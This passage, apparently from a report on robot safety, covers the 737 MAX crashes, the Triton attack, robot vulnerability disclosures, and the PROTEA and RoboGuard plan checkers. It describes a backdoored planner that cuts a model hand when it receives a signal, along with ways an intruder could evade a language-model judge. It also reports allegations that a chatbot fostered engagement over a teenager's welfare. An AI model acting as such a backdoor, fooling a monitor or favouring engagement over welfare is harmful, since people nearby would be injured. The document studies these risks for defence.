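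The next morning a different crew took off with the same sensor, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. The crew also had contradictory speed and altitude readings, several alarms and frequent calls from air traffic control. They didn't recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself, and didn't use the switches. Leeham News counts 24 times that MCAS moved the stabiliser and the pilots tried to correct it. By the end, one pilot was pulling on the control column with 103 pounds of force, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for a short two-handed effort. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

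A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, according to Key.Aero. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators, who named repeated MCAS commands produced by a false sensor reading as the probable cause. American and French investigators questioned the report's findings and proposed additions. The two crashes killed 346 people. The aircraft returned to service after a 20-month review, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design.

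The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), treated MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabiliser as separate safety issues. The FAA's directive, summarised in its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, required new flight-control software and an alert when the two sensors disagree, among other changes. According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, MCAS now relies on both sensors, activates only once, and never overrides the pilots' ability to control the aircraft.

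Leeham News argues that the reset error alone turned a helpful function into a highly hazardous one. The pilots could plausibly have handled a single push, but only if they responded correctly while dealing with several alarms set off by the same false reading. Boeing had also never tested the largest push at low speed, so correcting all three weaknesses was safer.

If sensors fail independently, adding a second one greatly reduces the risk of a false MCAS activation. Let *p* be the chance that one sensor reads dangerously high on a given flight. With one sensor, the chance of a false activation is *p*. If two must agree, it is about *p*². For an illustrative *p* of one in 100,000, the risk falls to one in 10 billion. The sensors will disagree on about one flight in 50,000, and MCAS will then switch itself off. The lower risk is worth these shutdowns because the aircraft can fly without MCAS.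 The same design would suit a kitchen robot, which can usually stop when two sensors disagree about where the owner's hand is. The calculation does not hold if a single cause can make both sensors fail.

The switches that saved the earlier Lion Air flight cut the motor's power whatever MCAS commanded, which made them a good safeguard in one respect. But someone had to diagnose the problem before using them, and the second crew never did. An emergency stop on a kitchen robot is better in this respect, because the owner can press it without knowing why the knife is moving.

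### Intruders and safety controllers

The people who designed these three systems wanted to protect patients, pedestrians and passengers. In 2017 intruders used malware known as Triton to reach the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such controllers detect dangerous conditions and shut a process down before it can explode or release poisonous gas. The malware caused a fault that made the controllers shut down part of the plant, and nobody was hurt. In 2022 US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack. They alleged that the intruders had meant to let the plant run unsafely while its safety system appeared normal.

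Unlike the Therac-25, the plant had a separate safety system that could overrule ordinary control. It worked in that an internal error led to a shutdown, but the intruders had reached it, and the outcome depended partly on a mistake in their own software. The scanner that stops the kitchen robot's arm would be exposed in the same way if its settings were stored where the planner, or someone who had taken it over, could change them.

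### A lawsuit over a chatbot

People have also blamed deaths on software that controls no machinery. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that the company designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged and encourage emotional dependence, and that it put these goals ahead of their son's safety. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and bypassed its protections, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

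These claims come from two parties in a dispute and carry less weight than an accident investigator's findings. If the parents are right, the chatbot had a misspecified goal that rewarded attention and gave too little weight to the user's welfare. The industrial remedies have no close equivalent here because a chatbot has no motor for an independent circuit to switch off. Protection depends much more on the goal, training, and separate software or people who notice that a conversation has become dangerous.

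### What would have prevented each death

A better goal would have helped most in the Tempe crash, where the software needed to account for people crossing outside crosswalks and to prioritize making a collision less severe over braking gently. MCAS needed a better rule for when to activate again. There was little wrong with the Therac-25's goal, since the prescription was correct and the machine failed to follow it.

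An independent safeguard would probably have prevented deaths in all three cases, but the safeguards differ in how well they would withstand tampering.

| System | Safeguard that was missing or disabled | If somebody rewrote the main software |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Hardware circuit that cuts off an excessive pulse | It should still work, because it doesn't need the software |
| Uber test car | Volvo's own emergency braking | It works only if the driving software can't switch it off |
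| 737 MAX | Comparison of two sensors | It may fail, because software makes the comparison |

The third column is inferred from the designs, since nobody attacked these machines. It shows why a fix for an accident doesn't necessarily protect against an intruder. The new MCAS handles a broken sensor well, but the protection is itself a program, which an intruder could alter. The safety controllers at the plant in Saudi Arabia were already separate but still had to be protected from intruders, which the EU's machinery regulation now makes part of the manufacturer's duty.

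### Selection and hindsight

Investigators study machines that have killed people, which limits what they can infer. Leveson writes that every software accident she has investigated or read about in 30 years was preceded by a risk calculation that persuaded managers it couldn't happen. Her criticism of such calculations is convincing in the Therac-25's case, but machines that never hurt anyone may have had equally poor calculations, and they don't appear in accident reports. She also observes that nearly all software accidents come from flawed requirements, meaning that the program followed a specification that was wrong. For the same reason, this doesn't show how often a flawed requirement causes an accident.

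Her example of the US Navy's submarine safety programme is stronger, because it includes the safe years too. The Navy had been losing about one submarine every three years before it created the programme, following the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963. In the next 54 years it lost no submarine certified under the programme, compared with about 18 losses expected at the old rate. Submarines also improved in other ways over that time, so the programme may not account for the whole difference, but chance is a very poor explanation. The programme accepts only verifiable evidence and doesn't allow safety decisions to be justified by predicted probabilities.

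Hindsight also makes the drawbacks of adding a safeguard look smaller than they did to the designers. It is obvious now that the car in Tempe should have braked at once, but Uber had some reason to worry about sudden stops. Before that crash, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed needless braking. The reports describe the one occasion when the delay was fatal, but investigators can't count the collisions it may have prevented. Designers of a slow kitchen robot have less excuse for such a delay, since an unnecessary stop usually holds the owner up for only a few seconds, though it could be dangerous if the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

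## Tests of robots whose software has been tampered with

Most of the evidence about tampered robots comes from researchers who break into robots to report the flaws, since investigators did not blame an intruder for the deaths described above and the Triton malware hurt nobody. The research shows what an intruder could make a robot do and how well some defences work, but not how often people will attempt such attacks.

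### From factory arms to lawnmowers

Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, studied a widely used ABB controller. An intruder who took it over could violate three requirements: that the robot sense and move accurately, that it not endanger people, and that its control program not wreck the machine. On a real arm, the team measured a loss of accuracy of less than 2 millimetres, which is enough to ruin some machined parts. They also made the operator's screen show that the motors were off when the arm was ready to move. They did not run the settings meant to damage the arm, but a technician who normally operated it confirmed that they would have done so.

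The false screen matters most for people's safety, because an operator who trusts it may step within reach of the robot. Quarta and colleagues recommended a switch wired directly to the controller, which a person would have to operate to make important changes of state. They noted that an operator can still halt a misbehaving robot if the emergency stop is an electrical switch rather than a software function. They also recommended code signing, in which the robot runs only programs with a valid digital signature from the manufacturer or the owner. ABB fixed most of the flaws, though some were hard to remove without disrupting the controller's startup.

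The same team asked 50 robotics specialists about their precautions and received 20 replies. About 30% had robots that were reachable from the internet, 76% had never commissioned a professional security assessment, and more than half didn't consider an attack realistic. These are weak precautions, but the sample is tiny. When six out of 20 people give an answer, the true share could plausibly be anything from 12% to 54%. Some respondents must also have skipped questions, since 76% of 20 isn't a whole number.

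Robots for homes and public places were no better protected. Also in 2017, two researchers at the security company IOActive found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots, according to the company's retrospective *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026). More recent disclosures involve robots that people already own.

In May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris showed that he could remotely drive a lawnmower at a person. The mower was made by Yarbo, which sells robot lawnmowers and snow blowers. Accounts of the demonstration differ. OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Makris was in Germany and nearly ran over a journalist in the United States, while Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) reports that the mower ran over Makris himself. A co-founder of Yarbo accepted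 the core findings as accurate and admitted that the company's first response hadn't reflected how serious the flaws were. Fox News put the number of affected robots at roughly 6,000.

In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in its advisory *ICSA-26-162-01* (2026) that an attacker might be able to send commands to the entire fleet. Yarbo's remedies were a new version of its phone app and a change to its servers, which would check who was allowed to command each robot. CISA had received no reports of public exploitation of the flaws. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, recorded in *CVE-2026-7413* (2026) that the mower's firmware also contained undocumented remote access that owners couldn't turn off and that survived a factory reset.

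Malwarebytes also reports that an attacker could re-arm the mower after somebody had pressed its emergency stop. A stop that software can cancel gives little protection against an attacker who controls the software. On the kitchen robot, the button should lock in place and cut power to the motors until someone standing beside the machine releases it.

Several security flaws have been disclosed in robots made by Unitree, the manufacturer of the humanoid in the Xiangyang museum accident. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that an unauthorised person could alter firmware updates and have the robots accept them. The flaw apparently affected the company's whole range as of February 2026. In August the researcher Olivier Laflamme reported that somebody nearby could take full control of the G1 EDU humanoid. Unitree had already corrected part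 of the problem on its servers in July. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed the rest (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Unitree released a version on 1 September that reportedly fixes it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), though Laflamme has not checked it.

How quickly a fix arrives depends on the company. In July 2026, SharkNinja changed its own servers to close a flaw that let one robot vacuum command others, so owners had nothing to install. Dreame, another maker of robot vacuums, didn't respond when CISA tried to coordinate with it over a flaw in its app. CISA published its warning in August 2025, and Coyle's *2 Updates Published* (2026) reports that notice of a fix came only with an update in June 2026. INCIBE lists no fix for the Vision 60, a four-legged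 robot that armed forces use.

A new public database suggests that flaws in robots are often fixed slowly. It contains 255 records of such flaws, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only 127 of them, or 49.8%, have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software. Manufacturers may have fixed other flaws without telling anyone. The database's compilers judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety.

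### A robot that behaves until it receives a signal

All these flaws give an intruder access to a robot. In October 2026, researchers at Binghamton University in New York State presented a delayed attack that such access could allow. They had compromised a service robot's planner, and the robot worked normally until it received a signal and "cut" a model hand.

This is a backdoor, and ordinary testing is a poor way to find one. The earlier calculation, in which 30,000 harmless trials showed that the risk of injury was below one in 10,000, assumed that every trial carried the same risk. A robot with a backdoor is nearly certain to cause harm when it receives the signal, but adds almost no risk otherwise. If the signal is one of a million equally likely possibilities and the tester tries 30,000 of them, the chance of finding it is 3%.

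The demonstration proves that the attack is possible on a physical robot. It does not measure how easily an outsider could compromise the planner, because the researchers did that themselves. It also shows why a defence has to check what the robot is about to do, even if the robot has behaved well so far.

### How PROTEA checks a plan

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan checker that does this, developed at the same university. Because a planner may be compromised, PROTEA uses a separate language model as a judge. Its designers assume that this model is trustworthy.

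A kitchen may contain hundreds of objects, most of them irrelevant to the plan, so the checker first narrows the scene to the relevant ones. It then goes through the plan one action at a time. The judge receives the next action, the list of actions the robot can perform, the current state of the remaining objects and the actions so far, and labels the next action "malicious" or "not malicious". If the action passes, a second call to a language model predicts how it would change the scene, and the program stores the result for the next round. If the action fails, execution stops, and the planner has to produce a new plan under extra constraints. Each approved action takes two calls, so a ten-step plan takes 20 if every action passes.

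PROTEA stores the scene because harm can build up over several actions that each look harmless. Altaweel and colleagues give the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table, and later uses it to serve coffee. Each action is ordinary by itself, since people do soak stained cups in bleach, so a judge given only the latest action has no basis for flagging the coffee. Even if the robot fetches a chair and wipes a counter in between, PROTEA's memory still lists the cup as containing bleach when the coffee is served, and the judge can use that information.

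### Results on HarmPlan

To test the checker, the team built a dataset called HarmPlan from VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. They wrote 91 harmful behaviours by hand and inserted them into 750 ordinary plans for tasks such as preparing food and cleaning. The harms fall into six categories: fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, loss of important items, and poisoning or contamination. Fifty of the behaviours cause harm directly, such as putting paper on a stove and switching it on, while the other 41 cause it indirectly over more steps.

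In the easy plans, the harmful actions come one after another at the start or end. In the medium plans, two to four harmless steps separate them, and in the hard plans, five or more. One hard example on the *PROTEA* project page is a plan for making toast. The robot puts paper in a frying pan, gets the bread and starts the toaster, then puts the pan on the stove and turns the stove on.

Altaweel and colleagues compared PROTEA with two simpler methods. In the first, the judge reads the whole plan and a description of the whole scene in a single pass. The second also uses a single pass but filters the objects first. Recall is the share of malicious plans that the checker flags, and precision is the share of flagged plans that are malicious.

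| Judge | Single pass: precision | Single pass: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 92.4% | 78.7% | plotted only | higher |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 91.4% | 53.2% | plotted only | higher |
| Phi-4 | 90.3% | 50.7% | plotted only | higher |

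Without filtering (the single-pass columns), Mixtral and Phi-4 missed about half of the malicious plans and did worst when the harmful steps were far apart. Filtering the objects raised recall for the three weaker judges by up to about 30% on medium and hard plans, and PROTEA's memory raised it further, as its designers intended.

PROTEA hardly changed the recall of the three stronger judges, and it lowered their precision by 9 to 24 percentage points. Seeing one action at a time, they objected to a robot approaching a bin, throwing away clean towels, or turning on a second light. The team recommends either the single pass or PROTEA for models of this kind, but the single pass is better on these figures.

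Precision understates how often an owner would see false alarms. HarmPlan has 1,438 plans, so if the 750 original plans make up its harmless part, the other 688 are malicious. With Grok-3-mini as judge, PROTEA caught 94.6% of the malicious plans, or about 651. Its precision of 68.9% means that it must also have flagged about 294 of the 750 harmless plans, or 39%. The same calculation gives PROTEA false-alarm rates of 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 26% with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 9% and 3% when those models read the plan in a single pass.

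Checking every step gives a judge more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly objects to a harmless action with probability *e*, and its errors are independent, it will halt a harmless plan of *n* actions with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

An error rate of 2% per action sounds small, but over 12 actions it stops more than a fifth of harmless plans.

All six judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably do better, but the dataset would still have a gap. None of HarmPlan's six categories covers a robot that strikes or cuts a person, which is what the Binghamton robot did to the model hand. Because the plans are lists of symbols, "cut the apple" is also the same instruction whether the owner's fingers are behind the apple or she is in another room. The checker can protect her only if the description of the scene includes her hand. If an intruder has altered the motion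 controller instead of the planner, the robot will move harmfully even though its plan is harmless.

The researchers also ran one of the harmful plans on a real robot arm mounted on a wheeled base, and the arm dropped a medicine container into the bin. This showed that a robot can carry out such a plan, but all the precision and recall figures come from written plans.

### Checking against rules

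*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) introduces *RoboGuard*, which checks a robot's plans against fixed rules in two stages. A language model first turns general safety rules into precise ones about the objects around the robot. A second program then uses formal logic to remove anything in the plan that would break those rules.

The rules are in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. A rule for the kitchen robot might read

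G(*hand on board* → not *slice*),

where G means "at every moment". The same notation can express order. The bleach plan would break the rule

G(*bleach in cup* → (not *serve from cup* W *cup washed*)),

in which W means "unless and until". Once a cup has held bleach, the robot may not serve from it before washing it, however many innocent steps come in between. The logic needs no judgement about whether serving coffee looks suspicious, and it gives the same answer every time.

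In tests with adversarial instructions, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. In PROTEA's tests, between 5% and 14% of malicious plans got past the three stronger judges. These results can't be used to rank the methods because the two teams used different attacks and tasks.

Altaweel and colleagues object that rules take expert knowledge to write and don't transfer well to new settings. The objection is a fair one for home robots, since a rule about bleach does not cover descaler, and a rule about cleaning products does not cover a phone in a kettle. PROTEA's judge can in principle detect a danger that nobody listed, although it did worst on the harms that depend most on knowing what people value, such as throwing away keys or a wallet. The few things a robot must never do with a knife are easy enough to list, so a rule seems better there.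 A judge could then cover the many more unusual harms.

### Two hundred false alarms for one attack

Nearly half the plans in HarmPlan are malicious. In a real kitchen almost none would be, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is malicious, and a checker catches 90% of malicious plans and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Over 10,000 plans it will raise

- 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 true alarms, and
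- 9,999 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false ones.

So only about one alarm in 220 is real. In general, if π is the share of plans that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

*r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

This checker's alarms would be right 98% of the time if π were 48%, as in HarmPlan, but only 0.45% of the time if π were one in 10,000. For half of its alarms to be genuine at the lower π, *f* would have to fall to about one in 11,000. To show that with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run the checker on more than 30,000 harmless plans without a single false alarm. HarmPlan has 750 harmless plans.

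The checker is still useful. If the robot makes 20 plans a day, 200 false alarms in 10,000 plans come to one every two or three days. A needless halt takes a minute of the owner's time, so halting is worth it on average if an attack would be more than about 220 times as bad as losing that minute, as any serious cut would be. But the owner would face about five needless halts a day at the 26% false-alarm rate that PROTEA had with GPT-OSS-120B.

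The safeguard is weakest after the halt, because an owner who has dismissed 200 false alarms is likely to dismiss the next alarm too, as the operator in Tyler did when the Therac-25 paused. It would be safer for the robot to discard the plan and make another without asking her, and to involve her only if a second, different checker agrees that something is wrong. If the second checker has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, she would receive an average of 4 false alarms and 0.81 real ones per 10,000 plans. Two language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, which would make the improvement smaller.

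### Who checks the checker?

Giving the judging to a separate program makes sense because the models that Chang and colleagues tested were much better at recognising hazards than at refusing to act on them, and a checker only has to recognise hazards.

But both defences depend on a language model that their designers assume is trustworthy: the judge in PROTEA and the "root-of-trust" model in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. If the manufacturer uses the same compromised model as planner and judge, one act of tampering disables both, which is the common cause failure that ISO's draft describes. Using models from different suppliers reduces this risk, as does running the judge on its own computer, with signed software and settings that the planner cannot change.

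The checker's information has to be independent too. PROTEA relies on a description of the scene, so an intruder who can alter that description can mislead the checker without tampering with it. A kitchen robot's checker could have its own camera, at some expense. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, catalogued 58 studies of attacks and 61 of defences. The defences mainly monitor and correct the robot's actions, while the integrity of its information about the world, its long-term memory and its network connections remains comparatively unexplored.

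If the checker crashes or somebody switches it off, the arm should stay still. This requires a circuit that powers the motors only while fresh approvals keep arriving. Such a circuit is simple enough for an engineer to inspect completely. The last check in the chain should not be a language model, because an engineer can't completely inspect a model with billions of parameters.

### What laboratory tests leave out

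HarmPlan does not tailor its harmful behaviours, or where it places them, to get past a particular checker, but a real intruder could obtain the same checker and practise evading it. PROTEA's recall is therefore probably higher than it would be against a determined attacker.

Laboratory tests may also overstate what attackers can do. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most powerful attacks assume complete knowledge of the robot and its model, which usually comes from an insider or a major leak. Outsiders normally know less and rely on trial and error. This is not very reassuring, though, because in the Yarbo case the way the company had built its remote access let an outsider gain control of other people's machines.

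It also suggests that attacks on robots may not occur at a steady rate of one in 10,000. A flaw that exposes a whole fleet could lead to no malicious plans for years and then thousands in an evening. A manufacturer might be able to detect such a surge even with a mediocre checker. Suppose 6,000 robots make 20 plans a day each and the checker wrongly flags 2% of them. That would produce about 2,400 false alarms a day, with a standard deviation of about 50 if they are independent, so 300 extra alarms would stand out. This works only if the robots report their alarms through a channel that the intruder doesn't control.

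These experiments don't show how many people would want to hurt a stranger through a kitchen robot and be able to do it. Liu and colleagues caution that the number of papers on a type of attack measures researchers' interest, not the probability that it will happen. No attacks on Yarbo's mowers are known, which is mildly reassuring, but that record covers only a few thousand machines for a short time. Meanwhile, finding flaws is taking less skill. In a test reported by Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs in ordinary software without any hints. Defenders can use the same models, but someone still has to fix the flaws they find in a robot, and nobody has confirmed fixes for half of the robot flaws in the new database.

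## How industrial standards limit speed, distance and force

A plan checker can stop a harmful plan only if it recognises the harm. Industrial safety standards require less judgement because their limits apply to every plan, harmful or not. They restrict how fast a robot may move, how close it may come to a person and how hard it may press against someone. Engineers wrote the standards with faults and careless workers in mind, but the limits also constrain a robot that somebody has tampered with, as long as they are intact.

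### Three steps in a fixed order

The standards build on what ISO calls the three-step method: remove the hazard, add safeguards, then inform users. According to OSHA, the manufacturer and the integrator (the company that fits a robot with tools and installs it for a particular job) are mainly responsible for the first two steps. The employer manages the remaining risks through working procedures, supervision, permits, protective equipment and training.

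For the kitchen robot, the first step could mean an enclosed slicer or pre-cut apples. If the arm has to move near the owner, the designer can also give it weak motors, rounded corners, padding and springs that yield on contact.

Warnings and instructions protect people much less in a home than in a factory, and they don't stop an intruder. A factory can train its staff and discipline anyone who climbs over the fence, but nobody supervises a robot's owner at home, and a visiting child hasn't read the manual. Removing the hazard protects best against tampering, because new software can't sharpen a blunt tool or enlarge a motor. But a household robot with a general-purpose gripper can undo this protection by picking up a kitchen knife, which most factory arms can't do. The enclosed slicer removes the hazard only if the robot can't pick up anything else that cuts.

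### Safety functions in ISO 10218

ISO 10218 applies the three steps to industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot itself. The second, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot once somebody has given it a tool and a task. Nelson Shea explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that the 2011 edition required only a few safety functions in the robot, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20. She works for the manufacturer Universal Robots and has chaired the ISO working group on industrial robot safety. She writes that every manufacturer has gaps to close before ISO withdraws the old edition, probably in spring 2027.

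ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" in the new edition, on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. An application includes the tool, the objects the robot handles and the task program. The same arm is far more dangerous holding a hot metal bolt than a box of paper tissues. Assessing risk by application suits a factory, where the arm might handle the same part for years. A kitchen robot changes application several times in one recipe, as it picks up an apple, then a knife, then a pan of oil, and nobody does a new risk assessment each time.

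The integrator first has to decide where the robot may go. OSHA distinguishes the maximum space, everything the arm and its tool could reach, from the restricted space, the part that limiting devices allow. The robot must come to rest by the boundary of the restricted space, so the limiting device has to act before the robot gets there. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds. It travels 10 centimetres before it starts to brake and another 15 while braking, so the limit has to act 25 centimetres inside the boundary. A steel block that physically stops a joint needs no software. A limit that a safety controller enforces is easier to adjust, both for the integrator and for an intruder who reaches the settings.

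ISO distinguishes normal, protective and emergency stops. The task program or an operator makes a normal stop. A safeguard, such as the scanner at the robot's base, triggers a protective stop automatically, while a person has to press a control to make an emergency stop. The new edition also includes requirements for restart interlocks, which keep a machine still after a stop until somebody deliberately resets it. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker wiped the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Wiping it made the sensor signal that the way was clear, so the robot resumed its program and struck the worker. The forklift in Washington State restarted for much the same reason.

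A person teaching a robot may have to stand within its reach with the power on. The limit of 250 millimetres per second applies in this manual mode. If she takes half a second to react to a mistake, the arm moves 12.5 centimetres at that speed, compared with half a metre at a full working speed of 1 metre per second. She also holds an enabling device, a three-position switch that allows motion only in the middle position. A frightened person may let go or clench her hand, and either action stops the robot. OSHA also describes a single point of control, meaning nobody can start or override the robot from anywhere else while she is in charge of it.

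Factories use a related device on some presses, which run only while the operator holds down one button with each hand. A kitchen robot could have two such buttons on the worktop, wired to the circuit that powers the arm. The owner's fingers could not be on the chopping board while the blade moved, whatever the software did. The buttons wouldn't protect a guest's fingers, though, and they would keep both of the owner's hands occupied while the robot worked, which might defeat the purpose of having one.

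All these functions work regardless of what the task program requests. If the program commands 1.5 metres per second in manual mode, the safety function compares the arm's measured speed with the limit and stops the robot if the arm is moving too fast. It doesn't check the program or who wrote it. But it depends on its own stored settings, and OSHA advises users to check periodically that nobody has raised the speed limit and that the objects the robot handles haven't changed.

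### Performance levels and robot classes

A safety function can itself fail, so ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related controls, defines five performance levels by the probability of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves people unprotected. Level a allows up to about one such failure in 10,000 hours, level d less than one in a million hours, and level e less than one in 10 million. The required level depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. The owner stands beside the knife every day and may have no time to pull back, which would call for level e.

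These probabilities are small for one machine but add up across a fleet. Six thousand robots running day and night accumulate about 53 million hours a year. At the upper limit of level d, about 53 robots a year would lose the safety function, though most would probably lose it when nobody was in danger. The grades are also based on failures that arise by chance. An intruder who sends the same altered setting to all 6,000 robots can disable the function on every one within minutes, even if its hardware meets level e.

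The 2025 edition also divides industrial robots into two classes. A Class I robot has an arm that weighs no more than 10 kilograms, exerts no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. All others are in Class II and must meet stricter reliability requirements. A bare arm within the Class I limits can do little damage when its controls fail. But 50 newtons is about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag of potatoes, so an arm within these limits could still cut off a finger if it held a knife.

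### How much distance a moving robot needs

Speed and separation monitoring protects people by slowing or stopping the robot before anyone can reach it. The robot has to keep a protective separation distance, which Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, define as the minimum that lets it stop before colliding with a person. ISO first published the formula in ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 specification for people and robots working together, and has since moved most of that document into ISO 10218. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out its six terms:

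*S* = *S*<sub>h</sub> + *S*<sub>r</sub> + *S*<sub>s</sub> + *C* + *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub>.

In this example, a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while its arm moves towards her at 1.0. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop at constant deceleration. The last column shows what happens if somebody has wrongly stored the stopping time as 0.1 seconds.

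| Term | What it allows for | Correct stopping time, 0.3 s | Wrong stopping time, 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*<sub>h</sub> | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.32 m |
| *S*<sub>r</sub> | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| *S*<sub>s</sub> | The robot's movement while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m | ½ × 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
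| *C* | How far a hand can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| *Z*<sub>d</sub> | Error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| *Z*<sub>r</sub> | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.01 m | 0.01 m |
| *S* | Total | **1.15 m** | **0.73 m** |

The person's movement makes up more than half of the correct total distance. The wrong setting leaves the distance 42 centimetres too short, because every extra tenth of a second of stopping time requires another 21 centimetres.

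The spare distance in the other terms doesn't make up for the mistake. Even if the sensor detects the person at 0.73 metres and measures her position perfectly, the arm is still moving at about 0.3 metres per second when it reaches her. If her hand was already 20 centimetres inside the field when the sensor detected it, the arm hits it at about 0.6 metres per second. The robot would have followed its separation rule throughout. Worn brakes, a heavier tool, a typing error or an intruder could each make the stored stopping time wrong. Measuring how long the arm takes to stop would reveal the error, whatever its cause.

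Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, explain that systems which can't measure how fast a person is moving assume 1.6 metres per second at distances above half a metre and 2.0 below that, since a hand can move faster than a walking body. They also give the standard formula for the intrusion distance of a light-beam sensor, *C* = 8(*d* − 14), where *d* is the size in millimetres of the smallest object that the sensor reliably detects. The 0.20 metres in the example is the intrusion distance for a sensor that can detect objects as small as 39 millimetres across. For a sensor that could detect a 14-millimetre finger, the intrusion distance would be zero.

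Slowing the arm down when the owner is near reduces the distance it must keep from her. With the same brakes and sensors, an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second needs about 0.57 metres. But even as the arm's speed approaches zero, the allowances for reaction time, intrusion distance and measurement errors still add up to 0.46 metres. An owner standing at the chopping board is closer than that, so separation monitoring with this equipment can't allow the robot to slice the apple beside her at any speed. The robot would have to wait until she stepped away.

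### Better sensors and what they add

Faster and more precise detection would shorten the distance a robot must keep from people. Bricher and Müller tested four kinds of image-recognition software that locate people, or individual parts of their bodies, with a depth camera. In a trial with one person and one task, tightening screws on an engine block, the robot finished at least 15% faster with the best method than with a conventional laser scanner, because it could keep working at speed when the person was nearby but not close enough to be in danger.

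The measurements also show that such software is far from being a safeguard. Processing the images took so long that a person could have moved as much as 1.4 metres before the robot slowed down. Methods that located body parts estimated depth to within about 15 centimetres at distances under 4 metres, but were wrong by more than half a metre at 6 metres. They worked especially poorly on the outstretched arms of seated people. In some poses the software didn't detect anybody, and an allowance for measurement error doesn't help then because there is no measured position to add it to. Bricher and Müller present the system as a feasibility study and say it isn't certified for use.

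The robot accepted changes of speed only through a safety controller, which turned the computer's decision into a protected signal. This prevents corruption on the last part of the signal's route, but it can't correct an earlier mistake. If the recognition software wrongly concludes that the kitchen is empty, the safety controller passes on the error.

Himmelsbach and colleagues suggest saving time by distinguishing people from machines. A conventional scanner makes the robot slow down for a driverless trolley just as it would for a worker. In their experiments, thermal cameras could detect a person's body heat from up to 4 metres away, which would let the robot work closer to cold objects. They argue that hitting a trolley costs only money. But clothing partly hides body heat, so the proposed system could mistake a person for an object and let the robot get too close. A scanner that treats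 every object as a person can't make that mistake. In the kitchen, an owner wearing thick oven gloves would be a hard test for the proposed system.

Podgorelec and colleagues monitored a large factory arm with a 3D laser scanner, and used a dummy for the first test. Their system can also load a copy of the robot's program to calculate where the arm will be shortly, which is more accurate than extrapolating from its recent movement. This works well if the copy matches the program the robot is running, but the prediction will be wrong if an intruder changes only one of them. The system's live measurements would still show where the arm is, so it would be safer to let the prediction slow the robot earlier but never allow a higher speed.

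### Limits on contact

The alternative for a robot that has to work within touching distance of people is power and force limiting, which allows contact but requires its force and pressure to stay below limits set for each part of the body. OSHA describes two ways to achieve this. A designer can build an arm that is too light, slow or weak to exceed the limits, or can fit sensors in the joints and have a safety controller stop the arm when it meets resistance. Only the first method still protects people if someone alters the controller.

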